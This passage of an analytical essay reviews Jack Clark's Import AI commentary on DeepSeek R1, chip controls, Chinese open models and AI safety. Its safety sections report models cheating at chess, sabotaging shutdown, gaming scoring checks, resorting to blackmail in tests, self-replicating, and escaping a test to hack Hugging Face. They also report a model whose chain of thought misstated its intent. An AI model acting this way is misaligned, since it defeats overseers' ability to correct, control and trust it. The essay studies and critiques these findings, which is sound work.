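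s1 did much better than the Qwen model underneath it on mathematics and science, but Clark noted that it did not approach R1 or o1. A thousand examples can hardly teach a model much mathematics. More likely they teach it to use what it learned in pretraining at greater length, which fits DeepSeek's own conclusion that base models already have "substantial potential" for reasoning.

The examples in s1 came from Gemini, a closed model, through Google's API, which lets other people's software query the model. Google could have hidden Gemini's chains of thought, and this experiment would then have needed examples from another model. So s1 is better evidence for Clark's point about guarding chains of thought than for his claim that R1 had ended the matter.

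### Chips and the American lead

Clark qualified his headline within a week, in *Import AI 398*, calling the response to DeepSeek "a bit overhyped" because "compute still matters". He expected Western laboratories to produce very significant models using large amounts of computing power that export controls denied to China. He also thought a new approach to AI would make the field more competitive "for a while", since several teams could do well before the cost of staying ahead rose.

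This is more compatible with issue 397 than it first appears, because a model can be several months behind the best and still give many people an ability they did not have before. But the two issues suggest different policies. Someone worried about who leads would want tight chip controls, but those controls come too late to limit what a small group can do with a downloaded model.

Amodei, Clark's chief executive, wrote mainly about which country leads in AI. In an essay on 29 January he called the claims about DeepSeek's threat to American leadership "greatly overstated" and the fall in Nvidia's share price "baffling", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models "7-10 months older" at a much lower cost, as quoted in Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*. He believed US export controls were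 slowing Chinese companies, and had already argued for stronger ones. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it stood to gain from the controls both men favoured.

Scientific American reports that DeepSeek trained R1 mainly on Nvidia's H800 chips, which the United States barred from sale to China in 2023. R1 is therefore weak evidence of how a Chinese company would fare after years of being unable to buy such chips. In April 2025 Clark described one possible way around the controls. Huawei had trained Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 8,192 of its own Ascend chips. He rated the model good but not world-leading, and pointed out that the chips still relied on parts from outside China.

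In June, Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that on some of Anthropic's security-related tests, both R1 and its late-May update were about six months behind the American frontier when they came out. The original R1 was roughly level with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released seven months earlier.

The gap varied a lot by task. On ten difficult hacking challenges, the updated R1 succeeded about 20% less often than Anthropic's latest mid-sized model. When Anthropic asked the models to speed up the training of another AI model, the updated R1 achieved a median gain of 8.5%. Anthropic's October 2024 model achieved 26%, its newest model 200% and an experienced engineer 400%. But both versions of R1 beat the latest Claude models on the hardest questions in one biological weapons test, and the updated version refused 4 of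 24 dangerous requests, while the Claude models refused about half. Anthropic ran these tests and kept them private. Clark argued that keeping them private stopped developers from training for them, but it also means outsiders can't check Anthropic's results for a rival's model.

Clark told the committee that AI was "a proliferation problem as much as a great power competition problem". He asked for stronger chip controls and for export restrictions on some model weights. Neither measure would take R1 out of circulation, and American restrictions on weights could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own. The measures make more sense as a way to slow the next, more capable teacher model than to undo what Clark had described in January.

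Developers might also not need one large data centre, which gave Clark a separate reason to doubt control through compute. In issue 398 he covered Streaming DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method for training a single model in several distant places. The computers exchange only part of the model at a time, keep working while they do so, and compress the numbers they send, which together cut the required bandwidth about a hundredfold. Clark imagined models growing "below the waterline" of the systems that governments use to monitor computing. In April 2025 Prime Intellect began training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with 18 contributors in America, Australia and northern Europe. Clark had predicted a distributed run of about that size by that month, and now forecast one of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December. INTELLECT-2 did not quite match his prediction, because it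 was a reinforcement learning run, which starts from a model that someone has already pretrained. DeepMind's real training tests stopped at 4 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, so in early 2025 distributed training was a much weaker challenge to compute controls than R1 was.

### From Hunyuan to Kimi

Clark had been impressed by a Chinese open-weight model before R1. In November 2024 he suggested that Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, with 389 billion parameters, might be the best open-weight model in the world. It beat Llama 3.1 on several tests of mathematics and general knowledge, though Llama scored higher on a couple of harder ones. Clark attributed the remaining gap between Hunyuan-Large and Western models to compute, and he gave much the same explanation after the excitement over R1.

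He used Kimi k1.5, from the Beijing startup Moonshot, to argue that DeepSeek was not the only Chinese company that could build a reasoning model. It scored 77.5% on AIME, just behind R1 and o1, and 62.5% on a programming test where R1 scored 65.9%. Moonshot had put more effort into collecting good data and DeepSeek more into large-scale reinforcement learning, yet their models had similar scores. Moonshot did not release the weights, however, so k1.5 did not help reasoning models spread.

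Moonshot changed course in July 2025 with Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model with open weights. In *Import AI 421*, Clark (2025) called it the best open-weight model available and placed it "a few months behind the US frontier". K2 scored 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, against 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 54.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Clark expected some alarm among policymakers but thought actual use would be a better measure of competitiveness than benchmark scores.

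The Decoder's *Kimi-K2 is the next open-weight AI milestone from China after Deepseek* notes that K2 was not a reasoning model and had no dedicated reasoning module. Moonshot added reasoning within four months. Willison (2025), in *Kimi K2 Thinking*, reported on 6 November that the new version also had open weights, and that Moonshot said it could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. This roughly matches Clark's January prediction and the qualification he attached to it. Once a company has a strong base model, reasoning can follow quickly, but few companies can build a trillion-parameter base model.

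Researchers also widely adopted DeepSeek's method. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American in September 2025 that almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models might have drawn on R1 in some way. Clark's forecast that the technique would spread has held up better than his suggestion that control had become pointless.

It is less certain whether this spread speeds up AI as a whole. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a 2026 commentary, quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist". The commentary treats such models as an economic threat to the leading laboratories. If customers move to cheap open models, the companies that pay for the largest training runs have less money to spend on them. Ball works for one of those companies, but the argument still conflicts with Clark's picture of open models and their data driving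 ever faster progress.

Moonshot's experience supports Clark's point about compute. When K2 came out, users complained that it was slow, and the company promised to buy more machines. A year later, it unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days because demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot still planned to publish the full weights by 27 July, so that other organisations could run the model on their own hardware.

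## What Clark said the new models meant for safety

In 2025, Clark worried that models would do things nobody had asked for. He also worried about what would happen to people even if the models worked as intended.

### Copying, cheating and avoiding shutdown

In issue 398, in February, Clark described an experiment at Fudan University in Shanghai. Researchers gave two AI systems tools for operating a computer, told them to replicate themselves, and did not intervene. The system built on Meta's Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials, and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in nine of ten. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, since five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

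Clark distinguished the ability to self-replicate from the volition to do it. He saw no major evidence of volition yet, though he thought there were hints of it in papers on o1 and Claude 3. If models began copying themselves because of their own "desires" and nobody noticed, he wrote, "we're in a lot of trouble as a species". In the Fudan experiment, the researchers gave the models the goal of copying themselves. Neither Llama 3.1 nor Qwen 2.5 was a reasoning model, so the danger of self-replication didn't depend on the new kind of training.

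Three weeks later, in *Import AI 401*, Clark (2025) turned to misbehaviour by reasoning models. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had told several models to beat a very strong chess program. o1-preview and R1 sometimes tampered with the game rather than lose. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when the researchers prompted them to.

That contrast suggests that reasoning training was responsible, but Clark attributed the cheating to intelligence. He compared the models to entrepreneurs and accountants who get ahead by finding gaps in the rules. The two models that cheated were also better at solving problems, so comparing four models can't show which explanation is right. The blogger julienp later ran about 80 open-weight models on hard Python problems and found that the reasoning models cheated far more than the others. This strengthens the evidence that the training was responsible,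 although reasoning models also tend to be more capable.

In the same issue Clark covered a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that writes faster code for Nvidia chips. Some of its best results were bogus because it had found a flaw in the scoring program that let it skip the correctness check. The system improved its code through evolutionary search, keeping what scored well, rather than by training a model. Apparently any strong search for a high score, including reinforcement learning, can go wrong in this way.

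Palisade also ran a study of shutdown, which Clark covered in May in *Import AI 414*. Each model had to solve a series of simple mathematics problems. After the third, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for another. In one version of the test, the prompt told the model to allow this. In the other, Palisade left that instruction out. Clark gave these counts of sabotage per 100 runs:

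| Model | Told to allow shutdown | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 7 | 79 |
| codex-mini (OpenAI) | 12 | 30 |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 1 | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 | 3 |

Clark introduced the item by writing that increasingly smart systems "really want to preserve themselves". The results don't fit that claim well. Google and Anthropic had also trained their models to reason, and those models complied every time they were told to allow a shutdown. So neither intelligence nor reinforcement learning can be the whole explanation, and something in OpenAI's training probably mattered. Telling o3 to allow the shutdown also cut the number of runs in which it resisted from 79 to 7. In most of the 79 runs, o3 may just have been finishing the job, since it had not been told that stopping mattered more. The 7 runs are more troubling because o3 resisted despite a clear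 instruction.

Clark had already explained why he expected behaviour like this. In March, Clark (2025), in *Import AI 404*, covered an update to a 2022 paper on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. The paper's authors could now cite real examples for many of their predictions, including models that edited their own reward. Clark then set out his own argument in three steps:

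1. Solving hard problems requires a good model of the world, and a system that has one will come to see itself as separate from that world.
2. It will then act in ways that reward this self, while still pursuing the goals it was trained on.
3. It will want to preserve itself and gain autonomy.

He concluded that people should expect a "volition for independence" in any AI trained on a broad range of hard tasks. The second step in his argument is the weak one, because a system could represent itself accurately without valuing its own survival. It could also resist shutdown simply because it can't finish a task once somebody switches it off, which is how Palisade described the old prediction.

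By July, Clark was drawn to a different explanation. OpenAI had fine-tuned models on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong advice on car maintenance, and the models began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers sometimes saw a model adopt what they called a "bad boy" persona in its chain of thought. A little more fine-tuning, even on unrelated data, reversed the change. Clark took this as support for an older idea that language models work by simulating characters. On that view, misbehaviour is a role the model has picked up, and developers may be able to train it out. He didn't say how this fitted with his March argument that the drive for independence comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

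### Harm from AI that behaves

Clark's other worry in issue 398 came from a paper called *Gradual Disempowerment*. Its argument, as Clark summarised it, is that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people to take part. As AI takes over the work, that need shrinks:

- Firms and individuals have less reason to invest in human skills, even before machines can do the jobs.
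- AI systems make more of the culture, and eventually consume some of it too.
- A state that gets its income from AI depends less on its citizens, much as some oil states do now.

All of this could happen without a machine disobeying anyone. The researchers proposed watching for early signs, such as laws becoming too complex for people to follow. Clark compared even a successful future to an invasion by friendly, very intelligent aliens who fit easily into the economy, and he thought keeping any control would be "tough".

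A paper he covered in July contains a partial answer. Researchers from the University of Hong Kong and the University of Houston Law Center argued that people would still find work even if AI could do every job better. They reasoned that an AI's time would be too valuable to spend on lesser tasks, so employers would hire people for those. This holds only while demand for the most valuable AI work exceeds supply, and they expected companies to increase the supply quickly by copying AI workers. It would also protect only wages, and it doesn't address the arguments about culture and politics.

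In issue 409, in April, Clark endorsed a related argument from the researcher Michael Nielsen. Nielsen thought the main danger was the power that advanced AI gives people, including easier access to catastrophic technologies, and that even a perfectly obedient system would give them that power.

Clark's essay in issue 397, published alongside his item on R1, addressed a more immediate problem. He wrote that getting good results from AI used to take technical skill, but that Claude now carried out his blunt, abbreviated requests almost perfectly. He said the remaining limit was his own imagination. He expected curious people with initiative to pull far ahead of others, and because neither quality is evenly distributed or widely encouraged, he foresaw "inequality on steroids".

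Clark's evidence was his own experience, and as a co-founder of the company that makes Claude, he is not a typical user. The same facts could support the opposite forecast, because more people can use a tool that no longer needs special skills. Clark saw this too, and wrote that everyone with an internet connection now had a patient, knowledgeable teacher. His two worries also differ on human initiative, which matters more than ever in the essay but less and less in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Both could be right if the essay describes the next few years and the paper describes a later period.

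### What a government could do

In April, Clark published an essay in *Import AI 410* called "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult". (Eschatology is the study of the end of the world.) He asked readers to imagine a senior official already dealing with a war, inflation and terrorist plots when an earnest young person with a PhD announces that something like a god will arrive in two years and may kill everyone. People with such views, he wrote, often don't realise "how completely crazy they sound". Willison quotes a similar joke Clark made that month, in which Ford warns that its cars might decide to run over crowds and calls this "a long-term research challenge".

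The essay then describes the official's options and their drawbacks. Export controls anger a large industry and raise tensions with other countries. Building expertise in government takes staff and money from other causes. Voluntary commitments mean negotiating with companies that have more people and better information, and critics will say the companies have captured the official. Passing laws uses up much political capital and leaves their sponsor open to attack for years. If everything works, the official has delayed a disaster that most people never expected, and the experts say the official did the bare minimum.

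Clark offered no solution. He wanted AI experts to understand why officials move slowly, but he assumed the danger was real. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a more basic objection to the apocalyptic tone itself, and argues that excitement about AGI encourages "faith-based investment strategies" in data centres. An official who accepted that criticism would have little reason to start working through Clark's list.

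In issue 421, Clark looked at much stronger measures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, had listed the technical abilities governments would need to slow or stop AI. These included tracking chips, inspecting chip factories, monitoring data centres, placing auditors inside AI companies, protecting model weights from theft and keeping track of leading researchers. MIRI also wanted limits on releasing powerful open-weight models, but R1 had already made such limits harder to achieve.

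Clark argued that society should be able to choose a halt, though he did not call for one. He said society currently lacked that ability, adding, "That seems bad!" His position is more moderate than MIRI's but still demanding, since the researchers said much of the machinery for a halt has to exist before anyone needs it. Anthropic later took a similar position, calling in June 2026 for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

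### "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear"

Clark's best-known statement on safety began as a talk at a conference in Berkeley, which he printed in *Import AI 431* on 13 October (Clark, 2025). He opened with a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find real creatures. He accused some people of spending heavily to persuade the public that AI is only a tool.

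He said he had come to believe this as a journalist and later at OpenAI, watching researchers get better results again and again by using more computation. He no longer saw any technical barrier ahead. The optimism in the title referred to his belief that the technology would advance very far, though he was also hopeful about controlling it. He described AI systems as grown rather than made, so that even their developers don't fully understand them. Anthropic's tests of its new Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a jump in signs of situational awareness; the model sometimes acted as if it knew what it was.

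Clark then turned to what he feared. His main example was from December 2016, nine years earlier, when he and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, wrote about an agent they had trained by reinforcement learning to play a boat-racing video game. The agent's reward was the game's score, so it circled a spot where it could collect points repeatedly, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark said that a language model trained on some confusing reward for being helpful was no different.

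In February he had attributed cheating to intelligence. Here he blamed the reward, which better explains Sakana's bogus code. But his claim of "no difference" goes too far, because developers can tell a language model what they want, and they had no way to tell the boat to finish. o3's results show that telling the model usually works but sometimes fails. A model that violates an instruction it was given is in some ways more worrying than the boat.

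Clark's second reason for fear was that AI had begun helping to build its successors. He described this as "AI that improves bits of the next AI" and said it was not yet self-improving AI, though two years earlier AI had only slightly sped up programmers. He could not rule out that a future system would have its own preferences about how people should design it.

Clark's proposals were mild for a response to a "real and mysterious creature". He wanted AI companies to listen more to unions, religious leaders and the public, and he wanted the public to force the companies to release information about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He expected some crisis to make stronger policies possible, and wanted the information to be available before it came. His April essay helps explain why he chose transparency, since that requires less of a government than anything on MIRI's list.

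### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied to Clark's post about the essay the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry or company bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

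Sacks could point to Anthropic's record to support his charge. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support California's SB 53, a law on transparency and whistleblowers, and that it had opposed a federal plan to block state AI laws for ten years. Sacks argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow American companies in a race with China. Large companies can also hire lawyers to deal with fifty sets of rules more easily than small ones can. The charge could be true even if Clark is sincere, because someone can fear AI and still favour rules that happen to burden his competitors.

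Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that he said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, would have preferred a single federal standard, and had backed SB 53 because Congress hadn't acted. He argued that simple rules with thresholds would spare startups. He compared transparency to the labels on food and medicine, and said that early openness could prevent a restrictive reaction like the one against nuclear power.

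The thresholds are a good answer to the charge about startups, but Sacks later made a version of it that the thresholds don't address. In July 2026 he objected to calling Chinese open models tainted by stolen intellectual property, since American companies build on them. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". Restrictions on those models would help Anthropic, whatever its reasons for wanting the restrictions.

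None of this shows whether Clark's fears are justified. Sacks thought they were exaggerated, and in September 2026 he told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The same month, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were worried, without asking for anything in return, and argued for product liability over a system of government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Clark was less direct when the journalist Derek Thompson asked him why private companies should build something so dangerous. He compared AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and said the main question was how to govern such factories.

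### Staged tests and ordinary use

Researchers designed the chess and shutdown tests to bring out bad behaviour, so the results may reveal little about how models act for ordinary customers. Anthropic's own work supports this objection. In its 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaking secrets when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in real deployments. A model might have recognised that the scenario resembled a thriller and behaved as a character in one would.

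The same study contains evidence on the other side. When Anthropic asked Claude to judge whether it was in a test, it behaved worse in the runs where it said the situation was real. In the preamble to his October essay, Clark wrote that it made no difference to him whether the behaviour came from some odd role-play or from real self-awareness, because developers could neither fully explain nor predict it. That is a reasonable answer about consequences, since a role-playing model can do real damage, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how often a model will take on the role outside a test.

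In the same October issue, Clark cited better evidence about everyday use. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In a set of disputes where online readers had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models took the user's side 51% of the time. People also rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality. A company that trains its models on such ratings will reward flattery, much as OpenAI's video game rewarded driving in circles.

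### What models did in 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. They took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, and the models were apparently looking for the answers. The incident resembles the chess result on a much larger scale, and it strongly supports Clark's worry about cheating.

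Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* points out that, in that summer's cases, only the Hugging Face models broke out. In other cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, an outside testing company had given the models internet access by mistake, and in another the UK's AI Security Institute had given it on purpose. The models still did things their developers didn't want, some of which would probably be crimes if a person did them. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* that one of Anthropic's models realised what was happening and stopped, while two others carried on.

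The objection to staged tests assumes that nobody outside the test gets hurt. That was no longer true, although these were still hacking tests, which are very different from a customer asking for help with a spreadsheet.

The most serious of Anthropic's cases also raised doubts about written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. It repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. Anthropic said the model had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and that its actions were consistent with knowing this. Anyone checking that chain of thought for bad intentions would have found a harmless explanation. In 2025, by contrast, OpenAI's researchers had been able to spot a misaligned model by the persona in its reasoning.

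Clark had passed on a different warning about reasoning in issue 409, from the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton. They thought models that learn from experience might stop thinking in human languages, which would make them harder to understand. Mythos 5's reasoning was in plain English, but it was still a poor guide to what the model would do.

The evidence for a drive to survive is much weaker. The models that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get test answers, and the Anthropic models were pursuing the tasks they had been given. These incidents also aren't evidence for or against gradual disempowerment, which Clark returned to in April 2026 in *Import AI 453*. That evidence would have to come from wages, hiring and politics.

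Self-replication capabilities have since advanced. In *Import AI 467*, also from 2026, Clark reported that researchers at the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and elsewhere had built a prototype computer virus that runs on open-weight models and uses the processors of infected machines to work out how to infect more. As at Fudan, people built the system to spread, so the result is further evidence that AI systems can self-replicate, but not that they would choose to. Such a virus could still be dangerous if someone released it deliberately.
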